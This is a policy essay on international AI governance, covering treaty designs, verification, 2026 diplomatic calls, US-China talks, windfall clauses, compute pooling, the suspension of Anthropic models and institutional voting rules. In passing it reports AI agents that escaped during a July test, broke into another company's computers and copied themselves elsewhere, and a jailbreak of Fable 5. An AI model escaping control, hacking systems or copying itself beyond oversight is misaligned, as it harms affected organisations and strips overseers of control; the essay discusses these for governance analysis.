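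A conditional treaty must also specify whether developers have to show that a model is safe or governments have to show that it is dangerous. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety. The researcher Luca Righetti instead assumes that governments will need convincing evidence of danger before they intervene. He notes that a model can answer hard biology questions without being able to help a beginner make a weapon. He suggests working backwards from results that would persuade nearly everyone, such as those from a trial of whether beginners can make a biological weapon with a model's help. Such a trial would be far more convincing than another set of questions, but it would be slow and need very careful safeguards. Since current tests can't show that a model is safe, Miotti and Wasil's rule could amount to a ban for now, while requiring evidence of danger would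 let most development continue.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. The demand is easy to understand, but an inspector couldn't enforce it as written, because nobody can tell from a planned training run whether the result will be superintelligent. A treaty would have to limit something measurable instead, probably computation, which would block some harmless models and allow some dangerous ones.

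A ban also needs better verification than a rule about precautions. A company that secretly skips a safety check gains a few weeks, whereas a state that secretly trains a model while everyone else has stopped could gain a decisive lead. As in the two-developer game, a larger gain from cheating requires a larger penalty. It also makes a 96% chance of finding missing chips less helpful if the state never declared them.

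### What governments agreed in the autumn of 2026

Diplomats are still a long way from any of these designs. On 21 September Støre and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which asks for three things:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before deployment, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
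- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds of capability.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries and the European Commission as signatories. The list on the Finnish president's website covers only 20 countries, because two of its 22 names are Finnish and one is Ursula von der Leyen's. The call stayed open for others to join, which may explain the difference. The 20 countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing.

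The world leaders' call for oversight is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call creates no agency, compulsory tests or technical thresholds, and that governments would still have to negotiate all of these. The demand for tests before deployment is also a poor response to the July incident, because that harm happened during such a test.

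Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objects to the whole approach, arguing in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a world agreement will take years, during which the companies can carry on. He thinks governments have lost control of the companies, not of the technology. In his view, Europe and the United States could end the recklessness quickly by enforcing existing laws against hacking, with prison for executives or fines in the billions.

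Spielkamp is right that breaking into another company's computers was already illegal. But hacking laws usually require intent, which is hard to prove against an executive whose agents broke in without anyone telling them to. Governments could also enforce existing law while negotiating a treaty.

In a letter of 13 October, about 400 scientists asked developers to keep frontier models off outside networks at first, which came closer to addressing the July problem. An inspector could check this, because a test computer is either connected to the internet or not. But the letter doesn't bind any government or company, and the scientists can only hope that someone with legal power adopts it.

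The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, includes companies. President Macron brought together about 50 people, many of them by video. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies as signatories. The states are Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face.

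The counts differ here too. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six states and ten companies, leaving out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and adding Sakana AI. The Dutch list is the better guide to the states because it comes from a government that signed, though it doesn't explain why Sakana AI is missing. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta.

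The companies promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks and to have ways of shutting models down, "including during training and internal use". That covers the stage at which the July agents escaped, which the September call had neglected. But the promise applies only to operations within the developer's control, and an agent that has copied itself to someone else's computers may be outside that control. Signatories will also publish their evaluation findings, except sensitive ones, in a standard format, and governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels.

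The Paris signatories were more timid about institutions than those in September. They agreed only to consider "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, and Stanciuc notes that there are no shared limits on risk. This may have made it easier for Britain, France and Japan to sign. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed afterwards that states could monitor models in different ways. Britain wants to advance international standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

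UN Secretary-General António Guterres has been more ambitious than most UN member governments. He welcomed the September call on the day it appeared and counted "runaway artificial intelligence" among three existential threats, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). On 23 November, in Bridgetown, Barbados, he called for a framework with independent oversight within a year. No state has to comply, because only governments can negotiate such a framework. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade them.

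### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have mostly preferred bilateral talks. The day before the Finnish and Norwegian call, their economic officials discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026). Trump had vowed a day earlier not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. After he met President Xi Jinping later that week, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). The next exchange was due by November.

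A communication channel and a dialogue don't limit what either country may build or give inspectors access to anything, but they could be a start. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972 they agreed to limit some of their missiles and relied mainly on satellites to check compliance. They took until 1987, 24 years after the hotline, to sign a treaty that let each side's inspectors visit the other's missile sites. That is a discouraging precedent if AI's abilities keep growing at their present rate.

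The most serious objection to inspection is that these two countries are absent. By the UN Panel's figures, they have 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, so a treaty without them would cover at most a tenth of that power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a much better start because the United States and the Soviet Union largely wrote it together. Both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The treaty survived without France and China, which stayed out until 1992, but it would probably have achieved little without the two superpowers.

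Supporters could answer that access to chips would bring the absent countries in, much as the offer of nuclear technology drew states into the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This might work on smaller countries, but it is less promising for China. The United States already restricts sales of its best chips there, so threatening to cut them off would put little pressure on China to join. An offer to resume sales in return for inspections would give China more reason to accept, though many in Washington would strongly oppose it. The American government would also have to accept inspectors in its own companies' data centres, which seems unlikely given that the administration objected to a British institute testing American models first.

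Governments can agree on modest rules even if they disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. A government that regards human extinction by AI as science fiction can still support incident reports and sealed test environments, since it would want to know if another country's AI agents were running uncontrolled in its hospitals' computers. Disagreement about the risk is a much bigger obstacle to a ban, because a government that expects great benefits from advanced AI and sees little danger in it has no reason to give it up.

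Training the largest AI models takes chips and electricity that inspectors can find, so a treaty could limit the development of new ones. Critics who say that nobody can count software are right about finished models, since no treaty can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Because downloadable models are only months behind closed ones in hacking ability, a treaty would also have to cover the developers of downloadable models, many of whom are Chinese.

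The countries that signed in September and November could begin without the United States and China by agreeing on a common form for reporting incidents and on what counts as a sealed test environment. They could also train inspectors in case a worse accident than July's changed minds in Washington or Beijing. A promise between those two governments to tell each other immediately when an agent escapes would cover nine times as much of the computing power in those clusters as a treaty among all other countries, though it would be less impressive than a new UN agency.

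## Whether equality requires designed institutions, and the bodies proposed to share access and income

Even a treaty that prevented every AI disaster would leave open who gets to use advanced AI, who earns money from it and who has a say. Distribution bodies would spread access to AI, computing power or the income from AI. The argument for them is mostly about money:

1. The income from advanced AI will go mainly to the owners of the models and of the compute, the specialised chips on which developers train and run them.
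2. A few firms in two countries own most of both.
3. Ordinary taxes and falling prices will not spread that income across borders.
4. So a body designed for the purpose has to do it.

### Owners, taxes and tax havens

Ownership is concentrated. The United States and China have 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received 63% of the world's business spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *AI's next compute layer is likely to come from outside Silicon Valley*. Nvidia estimated that Africa had about 80 of its chips before Cassava Technologies, a private company, began installing 12,000.

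Taxes can spread AI income within a country that has rich AI companies. The US government can tax Anthropic's profits to pay American pensions, but a Kenyan has no claim on that money. Kenya can charge sales tax when somebody in Nairobi buys a subscription, but it then collects mostly from its own people. It can tax the profit itself only if the company reports a profit in Kenya, and multinational companies have some choice about where they report profits. Chiocchetti, Moreau-Kastler and colleagues describe this problem for oil and mining windfalls in *When Extractive Profits End up in Tax Havens* (2026). AI profits are easier to shift, because a company can assign a model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country without moving any chips, whereas an oil well has to stay where it is. A 15% minimum tax limits this profit shifting in the EU, Britain, Japan and dozens of other countries. But a January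 2026 deal exempted groups with American parent companies from the tax's main rules, and most of the leading AI companies are American.

Foreigners may also have a moral claim to some of the money. *Democratising AI* (2023) points out that generative models draw their value from centuries of human work and creativity. Much of that work came from countries that will never own a frontier model.

### What falling prices can do

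The best reply is that inventions usually enrich their users far more than their owners. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2% of the gains from their innovations since 1948, and nearly all the rest went to customers through lower prices. Gill and Dhar, in *AI will not scale globally without new capacity infrastructure*, cite a projection that AI will add roughly $15 trillion to the world economy by the end of the decade. If developers kept 2% of that, they would get $300 billion and everyone else $14.7 trillion.

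AI prices fall extremely fast. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 compared the cheapest models that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a standard exam. A million tokens (short pieces of text) from such a model cost $20 in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. More recently, in the British tests of hacking ability, GPT-6.2 Astra took over the simulated company network for 61% less than GPT-6 Astra, which had gone on sale less than three months earlier. That is one task on one network, but falling costs are typical.

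Training costs are also falling. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance drops about tenfold every two years. This helps other developers catch up, and some of them publish their models' weights. The British institute found that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. A poor country that waits a year can therefore get something close to today's best models for little or nothing.

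This answers much of the worry about access. A clinic that needs a translator doesn't need the strongest model, and a few months' delay does it little harm. The delay is more serious for a bank whose attackers already have the stronger model. Running a large open-weight model takes expensive chips, even though downloading it is free, and companies may stop publishing their weights. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, warns against relying on commercial firms to keep publishing them.

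Low prices are much less reassuring about income than about access. More than a million Filipinos work in call centres and other outsourced office jobs, mostly for foreign companies. If AI takes over an American bank's calls, the savings go to the bank's customers and shareholders, and the Philippine government can tax neither. The Filipino workers can buy cheap legal advice, but they have lost their wages. The faster prices fall, the sooner this could happen. Nordhaus studied a period in which new machines made most workers more productive, so his 2% figure may be a poor guide to machines that replace them. It is still unclear how many jobs AI will replace.

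Low prices also don't give anyone a say. A subscriber in Manila can cancel her subscription, but she can't vote on what the next model may do.

The claim that markets won't spread the benefits of AI is weak for access but fairly strong for income, provided AI replaces a lot of labour. Most of the bodies that governments have discussed deal with access.

### Buying models and pooling chips

Ho and colleagues describe a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or develop AI systems for people whom commercial developers serve badly. They say the market might neglect these people because a model may not work well in their language or suit local conditions, because it may cost too much, or because its developer, to protect its secrets, may refuse to let outsiders adapt it.

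Gavi, the vaccine alliance, deals with similar problems by negotiating bulk contracts and promising in advance to buy vaccines that companies have yet to supply. An AI version could address translation errors such as the one that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya. The Collaborative would write a test with Eritrean and Ethiopian doctors and promise to pay for 10 million translations from the first developer to pass it. Developers that now ignore Tigrinya would have a customer, and donors would pay nothing if no developer passed.

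Ho and colleagues are unsure whether such a body would do more good than other kinds of development aid. A clinic that uses AI to translate also needs electricity, an internet connection and staff who notice when a translation looks wrong, and the same money could instead pay for nurses who speak Tigrinya.

The UN has tried to build up skills as well as access. In 2024 its advisory body on AI proposed a capacity-building network, which now has 27 centres, and a global fund, which is still a proposal. In Delhi in February 2026, António Guterres gave $3 billion as the target for the fund. Investors put 27 times as much into Anthropic in November. Gill and Dhar put the population of emerging markets at four billion, so the fund would amount to a one-time total of 75 cents per person.

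Computing power currently attracts the most interest. Whitehead's *Nigeria Proposes Pooling Africa’s Compute for Large-Scale AI Work* (2026) reports that Nigeria proposed in October that African countries pool their computing power so that researchers could do work too large for any one country. A month later, participants at a summit in Bridgetown asked governments, businesses and philanthropies to give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processors. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) also reports that Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, believes every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

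To show why a shared pool of computing might help, Gill and Dhar describe two engineers working on the same forecasts for West African farms. The one in London can try a new version every half hour, while the one in Lagos may wait days. But Gill and Dhar argue that chips alone won't close the gap, since a processor in Hyderabad is little use to a researcher in Accra without rules on who may use it, when, and what happens to the data. Particle physicists solved this with a computing grid that links 170 centres in 42 countries and gives more than 12,000 scientists access to CERN's data. No African pool has a budget comparable to that of Europe's shared supercomputers, which is at least €8.2 billion for 2021–2027, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *Sovereign AI Will Run Faster on Shared Compute*, an opinion piece by people who sell shared computing.

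The price of chips may soon be a bigger problem for Africa than the supply. Mint's *GPU diplomacy* gives a projected shortage of 7 million processor-hours for the continent. If that is a yearly figure, about 800 chips running continuously would cover it. Cassava's 12,000 chips could supply 105 million hours a year, which is fifteen times the shortage and slightly more than the seven European governments are considering for their new laboratory. Demand will grow, and researchers may ask for so little now because they can't pay. But a fund that bought time on Cassava's chips for universities might help sooner than a new data centre would.

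India shows that access can also spread without a new body. Its government has promised to offer 38,000 processors at subsidised rates, and computing there costs roughly 60–70% less than on the big Western clouds. At the Delhi summit in February, founders of South African and Nigerian start-ups told Mint that they would like to use Indian computing. But Indian voters may not want to subsidise foreign companies for long.

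Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, doubts that indebted governments should spend much on AI industry. He thinks they would do better to improve governance and business conditions so that companies can use existing AI productively. This is a serious objection to a pool of chips that poor states buy on credit, because the chips become obsolete after about four years while the debt remains. It is weaker if donors finance the pool.

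### Twenty per cent of a very large profit

For income, the most precise proposal is still the one that O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, made before ChatGPT existed. An AI company would sign a binding promise, long before it was enormously rich, to donate part of any profits so large that only a breakthrough in AI could explain them. The rate rises with the company's annual profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year:

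| Slice of profit, as a share of gross world product | Part of that slice the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so the 20% rate would start at $1.2 trillion, far more than any company has ever earned in a year. A company that earned $2 trillion would owe $160 billion on the $800 billion above that threshold, plus $10.8 billion from the 1% bracket. Shared among 8.3 billion people, that is about $21 each per year.

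That amount would make little difference to a Swiss family. A family of six in Burundi would get about $125, a useful sum in a country where the average annual income is at most a few hundred dollars. If the money went only to the 800 million or so people in extreme poverty, each would get about $210. Who distributes the fund therefore matters as much as the rate, and O'Keefe and colleagues describe that part of the design as in its early stages.

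The amount owed under the clause also depends heavily on how many companies earn the profits. One company with a profit of $10 trillion would owe about $1.8 trillion, or $213 for everyone alive. Ten companies with $1 trillion each would earn the same total but stay below the 20% threshold, and together they would owe $88 billion, about $11 per person. The clause is therefore mainly insurance against a single company coming to own much of the economy, and a company close to the threshold would have a good reason to split in two.

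Companies might sign because the promise is cheap as long as the windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. It would then owe $488 billion a year, but they estimate the expected cost today at about $650 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of cash gave in 2015. American courts judge a donation by what managers could expect when they made it, so directors could probably defend this promise. But if directors now think the chance is 10%, the same promise has ten times the expected cost. The best time to ask companies to sign was probably 2019, before investors had paid for shares in the windfall.

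Taxing the windfall would be simpler, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it might be better overall. But their clause needs the consent of a few companies instead of a political majority, and it can send money abroad, which legislatures rarely do on this scale. They also worry that companies would avoid their obligations through loopholes or creative accounting, or would simply refuse to pay.

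The clause might also make the transition safer. In the two-developer game, a developer gains by going fast only if the prize is worth more than about 91. The company in the 2060 example gives away just under 10% of its profit, and taking 10% from a prize of 100 leaves 90. Both developers would therefore be careful if both had signed, but if only one had, the other would keep going fast. If the prize doubled to 200, even the clause's top rate of 50% would leave 100, so developers would still gain by going fast.

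### Public wealth funds

A government could also own part of the AI industry and pay its citizens from the returns. Alaska has put some of its oil revenue into a fund since the 1970s and sends every resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, so Norwegians already profit from AI companies.

OpenAI proposed something similar in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026. A public wealth fund would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens, including those who own no shares. Dario Amodei of Anthropic leaned towards taxes in his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, and wrote that they could be general or aimed at AI companies. He also wrote that Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

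These proposals are generous by the standards of most industries, but the OpenAI fund would pay the citizens of only one country, and a founders' pledge lets the founders choose who benefits. Each person's share also shrinks quickly as more people are included. Shortly before the June order, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. A fund that owned a tenth of the company and paid out 3% a year would distribute $2.9 billion annually. That is about $8.50 for each American, or 35 cents for each person in the world.

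The case for a designed institution is therefore strongest for sharing income across borders, because neither private companies nor national governments have much reason to do it. This is also where the least is in place, as no company is known to be bound by a windfall clause and no government has proposed a wealth fund for foreigners.

### Who got Mythos back first

Access to an AI model can end suddenly, as it did for foreign nationals in June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the danger, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. In the version officials described, the user essentially asked Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic claimed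 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same without a jailbreak.

Anthropic had an interest in playing the matter down. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* reports that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. That is a reasonable fear about a model that is very good at finding security flaws.

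Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for Americans too. On 26 June the Commerce Department let it give Mythos 5, the stronger model for cybersecurity, to more than 100 American institutions. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) mentions major companies and government agencies among them. Foreign employees of the approved companies could also use the model. Foreign institutions had to wait until the department lifted the controls, which *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 1 July.

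So for several days an American power company could use Mythos 5 to look for security flaws in its software, while an Indian one could not. *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026) says India had joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber defence programme, only weeks before the order. Reports differ on how much access India lost. Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate* says some Indian organisations had already received early access to Mythos, while The Indian Express reported that Anthropic was still discussing it. In Financial Express, Neehar Pathare, the head of an Indian security company, called the result an "asymmetry of defence". His business gains from alarm, but his point is a good one.

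Whether the order made anyone safer depends on what else attackers could use. Switching off the Anthropic models protected Indian banks as well as American ones if no other model came close, but if attackers had good substitutes, it mostly deprived defenders of a tool. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary published by Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that attackers did have substitutes and treats the reversal as evidence that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere. But Anthropic also agreed to extra safeguards before the controls ended, so officials may have got some of what they wanted.

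The next such order could be more unequal. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider checking users' nationality. A company that can do this can obey a ban on foreign users without inconveniencing Americans, so the government will hear fewer complaints from voters.

Europeans drew opposite conclusions from the episode. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin told the Science Media Center that Europe must develop and run capable models of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't match models like Mythos. He would secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. In India, Pratyush Kumar of the developer Sarvam AI warned users not to "confuse access with ownership", The Indian Express' *Anthropic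 halts access to new AI models after US order* reports.

### Sharing weights, use or income

Kumar's distinction matters for any distribution body, because it has to decide what to hand over:

| What the body shares | What the recipient gets | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A model it can keep, study and adapt | Anyone can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies |
| Use | The strongest models, without having to buy chips | The supplier or its government can cut the recipient off |
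| Income | Money for whatever the recipient needs most | Payments can stop, or officials can steal them |

A body could reasonably share the weights of a translation model that is no better at hacking than models people can already download. Sharing the weights of a model like Mythos 5 would give every attacker a permanent copy. Letting people use the model without giving them the weights is safer, because the developer can watch for misuse and block accounts. The body could choose which hospitals, banks and power companies in every region get early access, so that defenders abroad don't depend on a list drawn up in Washington.

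Money is the safest of the three to share, because a $21 dividend doesn't help anyone attack infrastructure such as a power station, but it leaves the recipient dependent on whoever pays. A country could also receive generous payments, free model weights and unlimited use and still have no influence on what developers build next.

### Technology in return for restraint

Ho and colleagues suggest offering access as a reward to countries that accept stricter rules or limit military AI. Nuclear diplomats tried a bargain of this kind. On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the UN that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would put it to peaceful use and in particular provide "abundant electrical energy in the power-starved areas of the world". The programme became known as Atoms for Peace. This agency, the IAEA, was set up in 1957, but the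 United States mostly supplied reactors and fuel directly to friendly countries, which promised to use them peacefully.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty turned this into a three-part bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members promised to help one another obtain it. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

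Most states kept their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty was not the only cause, since many states had other reasons to abstain, such as cost or an American promise to defend them. South Africa built bombs but dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991.

Nuclear technology helped poor countries less than Eisenhower had promised. South Africa is still the only African country with a working nuclear power station, because reactors are expensive and need a large grid and trained engineers. Some of the aid also spread material that could be used in bombs. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor supplied by Canada, and the United States spent decades recovering bomb-grade uranium that it had sent abroad as reactor fuel.

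The nuclear powers kept their commitments least well. They have cut the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but none of the five has given up its weapons. In 2008, at American urging, the main nuclear suppliers also agreed to trade nuclear technology with India, which had tested bombs and never joined the treaty. That gave countries that had given up the bomb to get this technology fair reason to question what they had gained.

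An AI bargain would face a similar problem of trust. A government that gives up training its own frontier models in return for access to American ones needs to know that the United States won't abruptly withdraw that access. India lost access even though it had cooperated with Anthropic.

The nuclear fuel bank, which Ho and colleagues list among their institutional models, offers a partial remedy. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept enough low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan to fuel one large reactor. A state that follows the rules can buy from this reserve if its normal supply fails and it can't get fuel elsewhere. A distribution body could similarly keep an AI model in reserve, running on servers in two or three countries that are unlikely to quarrel with everyone at once. The United States is unlikely to let it store the newest American model there, but might accept one only slightly better than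 the models anyone can download, since a thief would gain little from it. With such a reserve, an Indian bank that lost access to Mythos 5 in June could have kept checking its software, using a weaker model for a few weeks.

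## Who decides, who pays and what stays secret

Anyone setting up a reserve model for countries that lose access to American AI would have to settle who decides which countries qualify, who pays for the servers, and how much to tell the public about the model's weaknesses. Inspectorates, testing institutes and shared laboratories face the same questions. *International AI Institutions* lists several of them as unsettled, including whether members should decide by consensus or majority, and how a body should update its mandate as AI changes.

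### Five members and three voting rules

Suppose five countries fund an AI inspectorate and pay $60 million, $20 million, $10 million, $5 million and $5 million a year. What they get for their money depends on the voting rule:

| Rule | Who can pass a decision | Position of the largest payer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of contributions | The largest payer alone | Decides everything |
| One vote each | Any three members | Can lose to three members who pay $20 million between them |
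| Two-thirds of contributions and at least three members | The largest payer and any two others | Can block everything but pass nothing alone |

If one of five member countries pays 60% of the budget and decisions need only a majority of contributions, the other four pay for decisions they can't affect. If each country has one vote instead, the largest payer may tolerate being outvoted for a while, but if it leaves, the institution loses 60% of its budget.

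The combined rule is a decent compromise between the largest payer and the rest. The other four pay only $40 million between them, so they can't reach two-thirds without the largest payer, but it needs two of them to do anything. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954 to measure power by counting how often each member turns a losing coalition into a winning one when members join one by one, in every possible order. Here the largest payer does so in 72 of the 120 orders and each of the others in 12. The second-largest payer therefore does badly, since it could cut its contribution from $20 million to $5 million without losing any power by this measure.

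The founders could give it a reason to keep paying by requiring each decision to have the support of members who provide 75% of contributions, with no minimum number of members. The two largest payers could then decide together. Without the second-largest, the largest would need the support of the country paying $10 million and at least one of the smallest countries. This rule also has a drawback, because the smallest countries would lose influence.

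A treaty that limits AI training can't do much without the United States, and probably not without China. If every country had one vote, a majority with hardly any computing power could pass rules that these two would ignore. Giving each of them a veto mostly recognises the power they already have to stay out. The voting rule can still stop either country from deciding alone.

Weighting votes by computing power would not achieve this. By the UN Panel's figures, the United States would have 75% of the votes and China 15%, so the United States could meet a two-thirds threshold alone and China could not block anything. Giving the two countries 35% each and everyone else 30% would let either country block a decision, but the two together could decide everything unless the rules also required the consent of some other members.

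*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips with built-in limits on their use, explains why a major state would insist on a veto. Without one, other states could vote to slow down the type of chip it mainly uses, or try to force it to share its technology. But the study also notes that letting a large majority bind a single state could prevent a dangerous concentration of power.

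*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, takes the veto much further. Its executive council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and could act only when both agreed. Other countries might attend some discussions but could not vote. The council would also approve challenge inspections, which are visits to places where somebody suspects cheating. As drafted, the article on the council would therefore let the American government block an inspection of an American data centre.

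The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better default, because a suspected state can't block a challenge inspection on its own. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Members have been so reluctant to use the procedure that it remains untested.

### A few countries first, or all of them

In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the signatories. At the launch, António Guterres argued for wide membership, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental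 AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared 15 AI governance bodies and agreements shortly before the signing. Those that admit only countries with shared values, such as the G7's process, put more weight on rights and safety than WAICO's planned design, which was open to any state and gave more weight to sovereignty and development. Part of this pattern comes from the scoring, which treats an emphasis on openness as a sign of favouring development. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. But they fairly describe the trade-off, in which a club stays small to keep its members united and an open organisation accepts minimal rules to attract every state.

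*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) gives examples of how wide participation can slow negotiations and weaken agreements. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to cut them by 38%, though they also negotiated much else. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement weakened its obligations so that the American president could join without Senate approval, but the United States later left.

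An organisation's founders must also decide how many countries have to ratify its treaty before it can start. WAICO needs only three. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, notes that nobody knows when the other 26 signatories will follow. WAICO's council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and, if consensus fails, two-thirds of those voting for a decision. With three members, two could therefore set the rules of an organisation that many others expect to join. With all 29, the quorum would be 20, and a decision would need 14 votes if everyone present voted (Magliveras puts it at 13). But a stricter starting condition can be worse, because it may keep the treaty from ever taking effect. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named countries and has never entered into force.

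Petropoulos and colleagues suggest tiers of membership for their European laboratory. Full members would have votes and access to sensitive research, while partial members would pay less and join only the safer programmes. An existing member would guide each applicant, and the founders would keep a separate say over expansion. Tiers suit a laboratory because a country can benefit from some of the research without seeing the rest. They would work less well for an inspectorate, since a partial member with a large secret data centre could do as much harm as a full member.

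Which countries should start an institution therefore depends on its purpose. A limit on AI training should begin with the countries that have or make the chips, even if there are only a few. A fund for translation models needs to include Eritrea and Ethiopia from the start, because a few rich countries could easily pay for models that nobody in either country wants.

### Companies and capture

A company can be a member of the institution, a contractor to it or a party it inspects, and holding more than one of these roles causes problems. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that some multinationals might have enough leverage to negotiate their own votes. Petropoulos and colleagues would let companies advise but not decide. This is safer, but a company would still have considerable power if nobody else could check its advice.

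In *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) see this as a reason for the UN not to attempt technical regulation yet. Computing power and AI safety expertise are concentrated in a few companies, mostly American, so they argue that the UN should focus on building agreement about norms while its technical ability grows. This is much more modest than the worldwide monopoly on advanced AI that they proposed with Andrea Miotti the same year.

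Regulatory capture means that an institution comes to serve the companies it should control, which can happen even without bribery. Suppose a new inspectorate has to define a sealed test environment. It asks OpenAI, because OpenAI has run more such tests than almost anyone, and OpenAI suggests a definition that its own environments already meet. An inspector who thinks the definition is too loose must argue with the engineers who taught her the subject, and one of them may later offer her a job at several times her salary.

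The American aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a congressional investigation later criticised the arrangement. The regulator had legal powers and decades of experience, which a new AI inspectorate would not have.

Cihon and colleagues give the World Health Organization's handling of the 2009 flu pandemic as an example of undue corporate influence, but an independent review in 2011 found no evidence that companies had influenced the organisation's decisions. The review did criticise how it handled conflicts of interest. The organisation had also kept the names of its emergency advisers secret until the pandemic was over, partly to protect them from pressure, but this secrecy led people to suspect improper influence.

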